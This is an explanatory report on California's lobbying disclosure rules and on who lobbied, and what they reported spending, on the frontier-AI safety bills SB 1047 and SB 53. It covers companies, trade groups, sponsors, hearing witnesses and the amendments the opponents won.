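# Lobbyists and lobbying spending on California's SB 1047 and SB 53

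## What do California's lobbying filings reveal, and what do they leave out?

In 2024 and again in 2025, California's legislature passed a bill on the safety of frontier models, the most powerful general-purpose AI systems. Senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, wrote both. AI companies, investors, trade groups and AI safety organisations tried to influence the text, the votes and the governor's decision, and many of them paid lobbyists to do it. State law makes lobbyists and their clients report that spending every quarter, and the public can search the reports in Cal-Access, the California Secretary of State's online database. (New York, where legislators passed a similar bill called the RAISE Act in 2025, has its own disclosure rules.)

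SB 1047, the 2024 bill, would have applied to models that took about 10^26 computing operations and more than $100 million to train. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), a staff analysis of the later bill, SB 1047 would have required developers to write safety protocols before training, build in a way to shut the model down, hire outside auditors, and hold back any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He objected that a law aimed only at large, expensive models could give the public a "false sense of security", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024).

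SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025, mostly requires disclosure. Frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and must summarise those assessments when they release a new model. All frontier developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, and whistleblowers get legal protection. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation.

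### Who has to register

California defines lobbyists by their direct contact with officials. The thresholds are in *Definition of Lobbyist*, a regulation from the Fair Political Practices Commission, the state agency that interprets the lobbying rules. A contract lobbyist, who lobbies for outside clients, must register after earning $2,000 or more in a calendar month for communicating directly with state officials. The $2,000 can come from several clients. In an example from the commission's *Lobbying Manual* (2019), a contractor who gets $1,500 from a corporation and $700 from a trade association has to register. An in-house lobbyist, who lobbies only for an employer, must register after spending at least a third of the month's paid time on such communication.

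Direct communication means meeting, phoning or writing to officials, answering their questions, or testifying. The rules also treat the governor's signature or veto as legislative action, so pressing Newsom to veto SB 1047 counted as lobbying, just like pressing a senator to vote against it.

A senior policy executive can do a lot to shape a bill without registering, because neither threshold counts time spent deciding the company's position, drafting amendments, briefing hired lobbyists or doing other work behind the scenes. An executive who works 160 hours in a month would have to register only after spending about 53 of them in contact with officials. Some meetings don't count either, because the Fair Political Practices Commission exempts an employee who speaks to an official as a subject-matter expert alongside the employer's registered lobbyist. On a technical bill about AI training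 and testing, that exemption could plausibly cover many of the most useful conversations.

The executive's pay may still appear in the spending figures. The state regulation *Reports by Lobbyist Employers and Persons Spending $5,000 or More* requires employers to include a share of the pay of any employee who isn't a lobbyist but spends 10 percent or more of a month's paid time on lobbying-related work, including research and preparing materials. So if an executive spent a fifth of the month on such work for SB 53, the company's total would include part of that pay even though the executive wouldn't be listed as a lobbyist.

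Volunteers, such as a professor who testifies without pay, do not register or appear in the filings. A lobbying firm can also take on a client for free without adding that client to its registration, according to the Fair Political Practices Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2025).

### What the quarterly reports contain

Both sides of a lobbying contract file a report. The lobbying firm lists on Form 625 its clients, what each paid during the quarter and the bills it lobbied on for them. The client reports the same payment on Form 635 as a "lobbyist employer", the state's term for an organisation that hires a lobbying firm or has its own in-house lobbyist. Adding the totals from both forms therefore counts the same fees twice.

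A lobbyist employer's report has four main amounts:

- pay and expenses for in-house lobbyists;
- payments to lobbying firms, with each firm's name;
- "activity expenses", which are mostly meals, gifts and other benefits for officials;
- "other payments to influence legislative or administrative action".

The last category covers nearly everything else the employer would not have bought without a lobbying campaign. The Fair Political Practices Commission's *Lobbying* (2016), a fact sheet on the category, lists consultants, advertising, polling, rallies, support staff and efforts to get the public to contact legislators. Employers other than government agencies must name anyone they paid $2,500 or more in the quarter, excluding payments for ordinary office overheads, and must attach a code for the main purpose of the payment. The codes are imprecise. If a firm charges $100,000 for commercials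 and $10,000 of that is for strategy advice, the employer can report the whole sum as advertising.

This is still much better than the old system. Until 2016, employers reported these payments as a lump sum without naming the recipients, according to the law firm Nossaman's *Spotlight on Lobbyist Employers* (2016). An organisation with no lobbyist must also file in any quarter when it spends $5,000 or more to influence state action, so a group that spent that much only on advertisements about SB 1047 would still have had to file.

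The filing schedule makes the reports less useful while a bill is pending. Employers and lobbying firms have until the end of the month after each quarter to file, so reports for July to September are due on 31 October. Newsom decided on both bills in September, before the public could see what each side had spent over the summer.

### What a reader cannot tell from the filings

The biggest gap is that the filings don't break down spending by bill. In a sample report from the Fair Political Practices Commission, a fictional care providers' association spends $116,556.96 in a quarter and lists five bills and one regulation, without dividing the money among them. If one of the five were an AI bill, a reader could conclude only that the association spent something on it, up to $116,556.96. A real company's filing likewise can't support a claim that it spent a given sum on SB 1047, unless the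 company lobbied on nothing else that quarter.

Filers can give a brief description instead of bill numbers. *Tech giants are spending more than ever to shape California politics* (2026), from the nonprofit newsroom CalMatters, quotes one for Google's 2025 lobbying: "technology budget funding and generative artificial intelligence". CalMatters counted more than 50 AI bills in that legislative session, so the phrase could cover many of them, and a search for "SB 53" would not find it. Filers also leave out bills they only monitored, and they don't have to say whether they supported or opposed the ones they list.

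California also does not require anyone to disclose which lobbyist worked on which bill, or which officials and staff members the lobbyists met (CalMatters, 2025). Meals are a small exception. An employer that buys a senator breakfast, for example, has to report the senator's name, the date and the cost.

In-house figures also depend on judgement, because a company whose lobbyist does other work reports only the lobbying share of that person's salary. The Fair Political Practices Commission tells filers to keep a written explanation of how they calculated that share in their own records, so outsiders can't check whether two companies calculated it the same way.

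Small organisations may be harder to find than large ones. A first-time lobbyist employer that spends less than $2,500 in every category files only on paper, according to the Fair Political Practices Commission, and could be missing from an online search. A client that hires a lobbying firm only to monitor or draft legislation does not count as a lobbyist employer. That exception matters here because outside groups in California often help write a bill before campaigning for it.

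### Committee analyses and hearing transcripts

Legislative records fill some of these gaps. Before a committee hears a bill, its staff usually publish an analysis that lists the organisations for and against it. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection published its analysis of SB 53 on 11 September 2025. It names the bill's three sponsors (the outside organisations that promoted it) and lists outright opponents separately from groups that would drop their opposition if the bill were changed ("oppose unless amended"). It also quotes letters at length, giving detail that no lobbying report contains. In one joint letter, the California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups object to the revenue threshold, the reporting deadlines and the size of the fines.

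The lists can be misleading. The support list for SB 53 has 56 entries, three of which appear to be the same organisation, Encode, under different names. Committee staff warned that some groups might not have had time to update their positions after amendments the week before. An entry for a trade group doesn't show which member companies wanted it to take that position.

Hearing transcripts are the best public source for connecting people to clients. Speakers state their names and whom they represent, so when a contract lobbyist opposes a bill for a trade group, the transcript links the lobbyist, the client and the bill. Transcripts omit anyone who lobbied only in private meetings.

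### Adding up the totals

CalMatters added up every organisation's quarterly reports and found that companies and other groups reported roughly $540 million of lobbying in California in 2024, a record, up from $485 million in 2023. Bloomberg Government's *Energy, Tech Led Lobbying Spending of $545 Million in California* (2025) gives almost the same figure. These totals cover lobbying on every subject. The Western States Petroleum Association, for example, reported more than $17.3 million. The filings don't show how much of the $540 million was spent on AI.

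The CalMatters total is somewhat too high because money that passes through a trade group can be counted twice. When Google paid a trade group $7 million for advocacy in 2024, Google had to report the payment and the group had to report spending it. CalMatters could not remove the overlap because the data don't show whether a payment went to another lobbyist employer or to, say, a media consultant.

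Ordinary membership dues, by contrast, can make a company's own filings understate its involvement. Under *Reports by Lobbyist Employers and Persons Spending $5,000 or More*, a company does not report its dues to a genuine trade association as lobbying, even if the association spends part of them on lobbying. Only the association's spending appears.

Capitol Weekly, a Sacramento news outlet, publishes a different count, which adds up what lobbying firms received and leaves out in-house lobbyists. Its *Q4 2025 spending on lobbying firms exceeded 91 million* (2026) puts those receipts at more than $351 million for 2025. The total in its *Special interests spent nearly $530 million on lobbying firms this cycle* (2026) is easy to mistake for the CalMatters figure for 2024, but it covers 18 months and only payments to lobbying firms. Capitol Weekly also warns that later amendments change the totals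 and that badly formatted Cal-Access data can cause errors, so small differences between published figures probably don't mean much.

### Lobbying and other political money

Lobbying is often the smaller part of what a technology company spends on politics. CalMatters found that AI and cryptocurrency companies put more than $39 million into California politics in 2025, a total that includes lobbying, campaign contributions and behested payments, which are donations to charities or other bodies at an elected official's request. Meta spent nearly $30 million of that, including at least $4.6 million on lobbying and more than $25 million on campaign committees. Of the committee money, $20 million went to one that Meta created to support candidates who favour fewer AI regulations. Meta also made 34 behested payments worth $1,245,000, but its total of nearly $30 million seems to exclude them, since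 adding them would bring it above $30 million.

Behested payments are not lobbying expenses. Google made one that year, of $10,000, at the request of Wiener, the author of SB 53. Wiener's office did not respond to CalMatters' request for comment. Newsom had also asked Meta for such donations, and a spokesperson for the governor said they do not influence state decisions.

The lobbying total also excludes employers' campaign contributions, which employers either disclose in their quarterly reports or report in a separate campaign filing that the quarterly report refers to. A lobbyist may not contribute to a state official whose agency the lobbyist is registered to lobby, but the lobbyist's employer may, and the Fair Political Practices Commission allows the lobbyist to deliver the employer's contribution.

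California's filings also exclude federal lobbying. If a client pays a firm $15,000 to lobby the California legislature, $10,000 to lobby Congress and $25,000 for a court case, the firm reports only the $15,000 to California. Federal spending is much larger. Lobbyists in Washington received almost $130 million for AI-related work in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government. Raw Story, a news site, put Meta's federal lobbying at $26.29 million for the year. The comparable California figure is the company's $4.6 million in lobbying, not its nearly $30 million in political spending.

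## Who lobbied on SB 1047 in 2024, and what did they spend?

Google reported spending far more on California lobbying in 2024 than the other big AI developers that took a position on SB 1047, but most of that money paid for advertisements against two journalism bills. OpenAI reported nearly $140,000, and Anthropic reported nothing. Trade groups made up most of the opposition at the bill's main Assembly policy hearing. Three nonprofits sponsored the bill.

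### Google and the journalism bills

Google was a leading public opponent of SB 1047. CalMatters (2024) found that the company reported spending $10.7 million on lobbying in California from July to September 2024, the quarter in which the bill passed and Newsom vetoed it. Google had never previously reported more than $1.3 million in a quarter. It averaged about $261,000 a quarter in the first half of 2024, so its total for the first nine months was about $11.2 million. A later CalMatters article gives $10 million for the year, which is too low.

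Nearly all of the summer surge in spending went to two organisations. Google paid $7 million to the Computer and Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a technology trade group, and $2.75 million to the California Taxpayers Association. Both ran television and social media advertisements against AB 886 and SB 1327, which would have made large technology platforms pay towards California journalism. Senator Steve Glazer, who wrote SB 1327, estimated it would raise $500 million a year. Both bills died after Google agreed in August to put $55 million over five years into a fund for local newsrooms.

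The two groups' reports fit this account. California Target Book's *SB 1327*, a table of lobbying reports that mention Glazer's bill, shows that the taxpayers' association listed eight bills for the third quarter, none of them SB 1047. The CCIA listed SB 1047 along with 24 other bills, but it spent almost all its money that quarter on advertising firms.

Apart from the $9.75 million, Google spent about $950,000 on lobbying in the third quarter. This covered more than 30 bills, plus the governor's office and several state agencies. A second CalMatters (2024) analysis reports that some of Google's money went towards fighting SB 1047. An even split of the $950,000 would come to roughly $30,000 a bill, but nobody outside the company knows how Google divided the money.

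Google and the CCIA together spent about $11.6 million in 2024, roughly $9.7 million of it on the journalism campaign. The CCIA reported nearly $7.4 million, according to CalMatters, but that includes $7 million from Google that is already counted in Google's $11.2 million. Adding the two totals to get $18.6 million would count that $7 million twice, an easy mistake to make when estimating what the industry spent.

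### OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Amazon

OpenAI opposed SB 1047 and lobbied California officials for the first time in 2024. CalMatters puts its total lobbying spending that year at nearly $140,000, about one-eightieth of Google's, but doesn't name the lobbyists or firm OpenAI paid. Jason Kwon, then OpenAI's chief strategy officer, wrote to Wiener in August arguing that the federal government, rather than individual states, should regulate frontier models.

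Anthropic wrote to Wiener in July asking for amendments. After Wiener made several of them, the company told Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Anthropic reported no California lobbying expenses until 2025. This may have been proper, because a few letters can fall below the state's reporting thresholds.

Meta opposed the bill too. Rob Sherman, a Meta vice president, told lawmakers in a letter that it would "make the AI ecosystem less safe" and endanger the open-source models that startups rely on, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory (2024). Meta listed SB 1047 in all three of its quarterly reports from January to September. It spent nearly $366,000 in the third quarter, when its report listed 30 bills. CalMatters gives no total for 2024, but it must have been well below the $4.6 million Meta spent in 2025, its highest year by far.

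Amazon spent more than $918,000 in the third quarter, its largest quarter on record. It had several outside firms, and three of them listed SB 1047. The California Target Book table shows six contracts that covered the bill that quarter:

| Client | Lobbying firm | Paid, July–September 2024 | Bills listed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | California Advisors | $60,429 | 20 |
| Amazon | Ballard Partners | $60,000 | 6 |
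| Amazon | Campbell Strategy & Advocacy | $60,000 | 10 |
| Meta | Axiom Advisors | $48,000 | 7 |
| Chamber of Progress | Brownstein Hyatt Farber Schreck | $45,000 | 10 |
| Thomson Reuters | Ellison Wilson Advocacy | $8,000 | 19 |

The six payments total about $281,000 and cover work on all the bills listed. Meta's payment to Axiom rose from $32,000 the quarter before, and the Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group, raised its payment to Brownstein from $15,000. Both increases came as the legislative session was ending, when several other bills the clients were lobbying on were also up for votes.

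The table certainly leaves out some contracts. It only includes reports that also mention SB 1327, so it would omit an organisation that lobbied on AI but not on the journalism bills. It also has no entry from Google, even though Google fought SB 1327 harder than anyone.

Some companies filed lobbying reports that didn't list SB 1047, which suggests they didn't lobby on it in those periods. Apple didn't list the bill in its reports for the last three quarters of 2024, and Twitter didn't list it in its report for April to June. Twitter's owner, Elon Musk, publicly supported the bill, according to the Los Angeles Times, but the company's lobbyists don't seem to have worked on it that spring.

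A filing that lists SB 1047 doesn't necessarily show lobbying on it in that period, because filers sometimes keep listing a bill after it is dead. Amazon and Ballard Partners listed SB 1047 for October to December 2024, after Newsom had vetoed it, and Ballard's list of bills was the same as the quarter before. California Target Book's *SB 892*, a similar table for another bill, includes a report from the nonprofit TechEquity that lists SB 1047 for January to March 2025. Amazon's payments show that it took an interest in the bill, but not what it wanted from legislators.

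### Venture capital

Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm with large investments in AI, and Y Combinator, which funds and trains startups, campaigned against SB 1047 mostly in public. In June 2024 Y Combinator organised an open letter from startup founders opposing the bill. Wiener replied to both firms in a public letter in July. He accused opponents of making inaccurate claims, including that developers could go to prison for failing to predict how people would misuse their models.

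The lobbying records show very little of this campaign. The Fair Political Practices Commission's *Lobbyist Employers* (2023), which covers the 2023–24 session, includes Andreessen Horowitz under its legal name, AH Capital Management, but gives no lobbying firm, bills or amounts. It also includes hundreds of hedge funds, private equity firms and other asset managers, so being on the list is poor evidence of lobbying on AI.

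Andreessen Horowitz must have spent less than $300,000 on California lobbying in 2024, since CalMatters reports that the firm spent a record $300,000 in 2025. CalMatters discusses the 2025 spending as part of the cryptocurrency industry's lobbying, and some of the 2024 money may have had nothing to do with AI.

Y Combinator isn't on the commission's list, but it may still have lobbied, since Meta is also missing and filed reports throughout the session. An open letter costs little to write, and a venture capitalist can post against a bill every day without spending anything that a lobbying report would include.

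### Who spoke at the June hearing

The Senate had already passed SB 1047 by 32 votes to 1 when the Assembly's privacy committee took it up on 18 June 2024, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024). Each side had two main witnesses with two minutes each. Other speakers then gave their names, organisations and positions. The transcript, CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2024), records these representatives:

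| Speaker | Organisation represented | Position |
|---|---|---|
| Sneha Revanur | Encode Justice | Sponsor |
| Ari Kagan, Teri Olle | Economic Security California Action | Sponsor |
| Lea-Ann Tratten, of Tratten Price | Center for AI Safety Action Fund | Sponsor |
| Landon Klein | Future of Life Institute | Support |
| Kimberly Rosenberger | Service Employees International Union | Support |
| Danielle Kando-Kaiser | Electronic Frontier Foundation | Support if amended |
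| Abigail Wilson | BSA, The Software Alliance | Oppose unless amended |
| Dean Grafilo, of Capital Advocacy | California Life Sciences | Oppose unless amended |
| Ronak Daylami | California Chamber of Commerce (CalChamber) | Oppose |
| Dylan Hoffman | TechNet | Oppose |
| Khara Boender | CCIA | Oppose |
| Robert Singleton | Chamber of Progress | Oppose |
| Peter Leroe-Muñoz | Silicon Valley Leadership Group | Oppose |
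| Grace Koplin, of Brownstein | Bay Area Council | Oppose |
| Tim Taylor | National Federation of Independent Business | Oppose |
| Stephanie Morwell | Consumer Technology Association; California Fuels and Convenience Alliance | Oppose |

No one at the hearing said they were speaking for OpenAI, Google, Meta, Anthropic, Andreessen Horowitz or Y Combinator, though the companies may well have talked to legislators in private. Brownstein represented the Bay Area Council at the hearing and was also working for the Chamber of Progress that quarter, so it had at least two clients against the bill.

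Daylami made the fullest case against the bill. The committee had just rewritten large parts of it, and Daylami welcomed the clearer structure but said CalChamber's basic objections remained. CalChamber objected that the bill would make developers liable for what other people did with their models and would require them to be able to shut a model down completely, even where a particular use posed no danger. It also thought the bill's thresholds for which models it covered were arbitrary.

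The other main opposition witness, whom the transcript doesn't name, ran a small San Diego company that uses AI to forecast the weather for farmers and landowners. The witness admitted that the bill wouldn't cover the company's AI, but argued that rules for the largest models would hurt the smaller firms that build on them. A few minutes earlier, Wiener had complained that tiny startups were being told the bill would apply to them, which he called "scare tactics online."

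Some opponents wanted to change the bill rather than defeat it. California Life Sciences was negotiating with Wiener's staff for an exemption for its industry, and BSA would have dropped its opposition in return for changes. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, offered to support the bill if Wiener made changes. The transcript doesn't list the changes BSA or the foundation had asked for.

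### The sponsors

The three sponsors were quite different. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund is the advocacy arm of the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit that researches catastrophic risks from AI. Encode Justice is a youth group that Revanur, who was 19 at the time of the hearing, founded in San Jose in 2020. Economic Security California Action works mostly on economic policy and sent Kagan, who had founded an AI startup, to testify.

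Tratten was the only one of the sponsors' speakers from an outside lobbying firm. Wiener also brought Chris Painter, policy director of METR, to answer technical questions. METR is a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities.

Kagan argued that the big developers had already promised to do much of what the bill required. Google, Meta and OpenAI had made similar safety commitments at a summit in Seoul a month earlier. Kagan said a law would stop careful companies from losing ground to careless ones.

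There is no good public figure for what the sponsors spent. CalMatters' articles on 2024 lobbying don't mention them, and the Target Book table would miss them because they had no obvious reason to lobby on SB 1327. Tratten's appearance shows that the Action Fund had a contract lobbyist, but not how much it paid him or her. The transcript also shows that the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, supported the bill, but doesn't indicate what it spent.

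Opponents criticized the sponsors' funding, but lobbying reports don't show where a nonprofit gets its money. The Center for AI Safety had received millions of dollars from Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), a grantmaker funded mainly by Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Critics portrayed SB 1047 as the project of a few rich donors connected to effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the ways to do the most good.

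They also objected that Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, had a stake in Gray Swan, an AI safety company that might have gained customers from the bill's auditing rules. Hendrycks gave up the stake in July 2024 and challenged the venture capitalists who opposed the bill to give up their own AI investments.

### Newsom's veto

Newsom's veto message doesn't mention lobbying. Newsom objected mainly that the bill covered models based on their size and cost. In a passage quoted by the IAPP, an association for privacy professionals, he wrote that the bill ignored whether a system would be "deployed in high-risk environments". He argued that smaller, specialised models could be just as dangerous, while the bill would put strict rules on even the basic functions of a large one. He agreed that California shouldn't wait for a catastrophe before acting, but wanted rules based on better evidence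 about what AI systems can do.

Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer who supported the bill and reprinted Newsom's veto message on the blog thezvi, thought Newsom had made the requirements sound heavier than they were. Mowshowitz read the bill as mostly requiring a developer to have a safety policy, publish it and follow it. In a joint statement, *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024), the bill's sponsors, Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action, called the veto a setback for responsible AI development around the world.

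Some of Newsom's reasoning resembles what CalChamber had told the Assembly in June, when Daylami called the thresholds arbitrary and said the shutdown requirement wasn't based on risk. The resemblance is weak evidence that lobbyists persuaded Newsom, because academics, members of Congress and startup founders were making similar arguments in public.

Ballard Partners reported lobbying the governor's office for Amazon between July and September about alcohol policy and six bills, including SB 1047. The filing doesn't include what Ballard asked for. Google gave $107,500 to 39 legislators and the lieutenant governor on 13 September, while the bill was awaiting Newsom's decision, but Newsom wasn't among the recipients.

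Accounts differ on how much lobbying there was. *California's governor vetoes controversial AI safety bill* (Brice, 2024) describes "an intense lobbying campaign" by the technology industry. Revanur told the June hearing that big technology companies were fighting the bill with "destructive fearmongering". Wiener, who had reason to blame lobbyists, was more restrained about Google, telling CalMatters after the veto, "It was not a tidal wave of activity." He added that the company seemed more focused on the journalism bills in the Capitol and had opposed SB 1047 mostly online.

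CalMatters wrote that Google "got its way" on both AI and journalism. But CalMatters counts any bill that passes the Legislature as a lobbying success for its supporters, even if the governor vetoes it, so SB 1047 would count as a win for the bill's sponsors.

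## Who lobbied on SB 53 in 2025, and how did the line-up change?

SB 53 met quieter opposition than SB 1047, and Anthropic, one of the big AI developers, formally supported it. OpenAI, Meta and Google don't appear on either side in the Legislature's final lists of positions, and all the listed opponents are trade and business groups. Meta and Google each reported millions of dollars of California lobbying in 2025, but both also lobbied on a bill about children's chatbots, and the clearest signs of a late surge in lobbying concern that bill.

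### What companies and groups reported

CalMatters gives full-year totals for five companies that build or invest in AI and for TechEquity, a nonprofit that favours AI regulation. *Inside the Lobbying Frenzy Over California's AI Companion Bills* (Lima-Strong, 2025) reviews the January to June filings of trade groups and other nonprofits.

| Client | Period in 2025 | Reported spending, all subjects |
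|---|---|---|
| Meta | Full year | At least $4.6 million |
| Google | Full year | More than $3.5 million |
| Andreessen Horowitz | Full year | About $300,000 |
| Anthropic | Full year | More than $200,000 |
| TechEquity | Full year | Nearly $200,000 |
| OpenAI | Full year | More than $155,000 |
| Chamber of Progress | January–June | Nearly $200,000 |
| TechNet | January–June | Nearly $200,000 |
| Common Sense Media | January–June | More than $94,000 |
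| CCIA | January–June | $60,000 |
| American Innovators Network | January–June | $40,000 |
| Tech Oversight California | January–June | $1,500 |

Meta and Google spent more than 90% of the five companies' combined total of about $8.8 million. Google's spending was less than a third of its 2024 total, which the advertisements against the journalism bills had inflated. OpenAI's spending rose by about 10%. In its first year of reported California lobbying, Anthropic spent more than OpenAI.

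The Chamber of Progress, whose funders include Google, Apple and Amazon, seems to have spent more in six months than OpenAI did all year. Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator lead the American Innovators Network, a newer coalition of startups. TechEquity's figure covers "state issue advocacy", which may include more than lobbying.

The Daily Journal's *Tech lobbying surge may signal momentum for AI rules* (2026) also puts Meta's spending at nearly $5 million and Google's at more than $3 million. These figures are compatible with CalMatters' and probably differ only because of rounding or amended reports.

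July to September is the most important quarter because the Legislature passed SB 53 and Newsom signed it then. Lima-Strong wrote before lobbying reports for that quarter were due, and CalMatters gives only annual totals. The Daily Journal found that Meta's and Google's spending jumped in the second half of the year but gives no quarterly figures.

Neither CalMatters nor the Daily Journal names the lobbying firms or registered lobbyists these companies used in 2025. Robert Boykin of TechNet, Aodhan Downey of the CCIA and Collin McCune of Andreessen Horowitz were among those who spoke publicly for organisations involved in the AI debates. Some of these speakers may have been registered lobbyists, but their comments to reporters aren't evidence that they were.

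### The bills on chatbots and automated decisions

AB 1064, by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, would have banned AI companions for children unless the companions were "not foreseeably capable" of harmful conduct, such as encouraging self-harm. Meta and Google both listed it in their lobbying reports. Bauer-Kahan told a conference in February 2026 that social media companies had spent more than $1 million on new lobbyists in the last week of the session to fight the bill.

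That would be over six times what OpenAI spent on California lobbying all year. The Daily Journal found the claim hard to verify but thought the jump in spending gave it some support. Bauer-Kahan also said the lobbying kept the bill from reaching the governor, which is wrong because Newsom vetoed it.

Opponents of AB 1064 advertised too. Lima-Strong found that the American Innovators Network spent more than $50,000 in three months on over 90 digital ads about California politics. More than two dozen attacked AB 1064, and dozens more attacked another of Bauer-Kahan's AI bills. TechNet spent about $10,000 on ads against AB 1064.

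AB 1018, also by Bauer-Kahan, would have regulated automated systems that businesses use to make important decisions about people. SB 53 covered only a handful of AI developers, while AB 1018 could have affected companies that had never trained a model. The California Chamber of Commerce's *AB 1018 (Bauer-Kahan) Automated Decision Systems* (2025), a coalition letter from August, objected that the bill targeted businesses of all sizes in every industry. According to CalMatters' *AB 1018* (2025), the Senate moved the bill to its inactive file on 13 September at Wiener's request, which postponed the dispute until 2026.

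The California Target Book's *California Legislature* roughly estimates lobbying spending on each bill by dividing the payments in each lobbying filing evenly among the bills the filing mentions. By that method, AB 1018 attracted about $2.27 million across 227 filings, the third-highest total of any bill in the 2025–26 session. SB 7, on automated decisions in employment, attracted just over $1 million. SB 53 isn't in the top 20, so its total is below the twentieth bill's $932,710.

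That ceiling covers everyone who lobbied on SB 53, on both sides. It is an estimate, because the even split is a guess. A filing that describes a subject without giving a bill number would presumably add nothing to any bill's total. The method can also mix up bills from different sessions that share a number. Even so, lobbyists' clients very likely spent more on AB 1018 than on SB 53.

### Who took a position on SB 53

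SB 53 began as a much smaller bill. The March 2025 version included protections for whistleblowers at AI companies and plans for a public computing cluster called CalCompute. The Senate Governmental Organization Committee's analysis listed 12 supporters and no opponents, and the Senate passed the bill 37–0 in May.

In July, Wiener added the requirements for developers to publish safety protocols and report incidents, according to a press release from Encode AI (2025). Within days, *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), which the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection prepared for the 16 July hearing, listed the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress as opposed. CalChamber and a coalition of technology trade groups also opposed the bill but would drop their opposition if Wiener made changes.

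The committee made the bill stricter anyway by requiring annual outside audits from 2030, but it also exempted developers with less than $100 million in annual revenue. Bloomberg Law's *California Lawmakers Beef Up AI Safety Bill Over Tech Opposition* (2025) reported that the bill advanced with no votes against it.

The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection recorded the final positions in its analysis of 11 September. The line-up had changed since SB 1047:

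| Organisation | SB 1047, 2024 | SB 53, September 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Encode; Economic Security California Action | Sponsors | Sponsors |
| Center for AI Safety Action Fund | Sponsor | Not listed |
| Secure AI Project | Not a sponsor | Sponsor |
| Anthropic | Sought amendments, then cautiously favourable | Support |
| OpenAI, Meta, Google | Opposed | Not listed |
| CalChamber, TechNet, CCIA | Oppose | Oppose unless amended |
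| Chamber of Progress, Silicon Valley Leadership Group, Consumer Technology Association | Oppose | Oppose |
| BSA | Oppose unless amended | Oppose |

Anthropic told the committee that SB 53 relied on disclosure instead of the "prescriptive technical mandates that plagued last year's efforts". It would have preferred a federal law but didn't want to wait for one. The company already published a safety policy and detailed reports on its models, so complying would take little extra work. It also argued that, without a law, competition could tempt developers to cut back their safety programmes.

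The trade groups' argument had changed since 2024. At the SB 1047 hearing, opponents had warned that rules for the largest models would hurt small companies. CalChamber, the CCIA and TechNet now objected that SB 53 left out small developers, and cited the Chinese company DeepSeek as proof that a smaller company could build a powerful model. They also wanted the bill to make clear that developers weren't responsible for models that unrelated companies had substantially modified.

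Press accounts give the AI companies a bigger role than the lists do. Industry Insider's *Newsom Signs Hot-Button AI Frontier Bill* calls Meta and OpenAI "among the largest and most vocal opponents of the bill" and refers to a "massive outpouring of late-session lobbying dollars". The article doesn't give a lobbying figure or quote anyone from Meta, and the millions it describes in any detail went to political committees. OpenAI reported spending about $155,000 on lobbying for the whole year, so it can't have spent millions on SB 53.

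Still, the companies' absence from the lists doesn't show that they were neutral. According to Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance*, opponents were complaining more in Wiener's office than in public. They said the bill would create needless paperwork, expose trade secrets and add to a patchwork of state laws. A company can make those arguments in a meeting without sending the committee a letter, and its trade group can oppose the bill on its behalf.

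Andreessen Horowitz isn't on the lists either, but it publicly opposed the bill. McCune, the firm's head of government affairs, told Reuters that SB 53 could lead to "a patchwork of 50 compliance regimes" that startups wouldn't have the resources to navigate.

### OpenAI's letter and political hires

The best evidence of OpenAI's position is a letter to Newsom from Chris Lehane, its chief global affairs officer, dated 11 August 2025. Lehane (2025), in *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*, asked California to treat a developer as complying with state rules if it had done either of two things:

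- signed a parallel set of rules, such as the European Union's code of practice for AI;
- made a safety agreement with a relevant federal agency.

OpenAI would have qualified under Lehane's proposal almost immediately, because it had announced the week before that it would sign the EU code and was already working with the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation. According to Transformer, the EU code requires developers to write safety frameworks but not to publish them in full, so the proposal could have freed OpenAI from the main duty in SB 53.

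Lehane referred to requirements "being contemplated in California" without naming SB 53. He warned against creating an AI version of the California Environmental Quality Act, a state law that critics blame for slowing construction. He also asked the state to exempt smaller developers from rules that larger companies could handle more easily, the opposite of what CalChamber and its allies wanted.

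Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, thought OpenAI's appeal to federal leadership was disingenuous because the company had never set out coherent principles for federal AI regulation. He suspected that OpenAI simply wanted fewer bills.

SB 53 contains a much narrower version of Lehane's idea. Companies can't comply just by signing the EU code, but the state's Office of Emergency Services may designate federal laws, regulations or guidance as an alternative if they are at least as strict as SB 53.

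According to Transformer, Politico reported in August that OpenAI had hired more than half a dozen lobbyists with Democratic ties over the previous year, including Lehane. News stories can use "lobbyist" for anyone who works to influence government, and neither the letter to the governor nor Transformer's article shows that Lehane or the others had registered in California. One such letter would be very unlikely to bring an executive near the registration threshold.

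OpenAI's $155,000 total also makes it unlikely that the whole group was lobbying California full time, since that is little money for half a dozen senior people. More likely, most of them worked on other governments or elections, or did political work that stayed below the reporting thresholds.

### What the opponents won

The Assembly amended SB 53 on 5 September, and the changes were substantial enough to send the bill back to the privacy committee. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection lists the ways the bill had narrowed since July "to address opposition concerns". The main ones were:

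- dropping the independent audits;
- cutting the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million;
- raising the revenue threshold for the strictest duties from $100 million to $500 million;
- taking away the attorney general's power to change which developers the law covers, and leaving the Department of Technology to make recommendations to the Legislature;
- removing contractors from the whistleblower protections;
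- letting developers send summaries of risk assessments for internally used models to the state confidentially, instead of publishing the assessments;
- limiting some categories of reportable incident to those that cause actual harm;
- preventing cities and counties from passing their own rules on catastrophic risks from frontier models.

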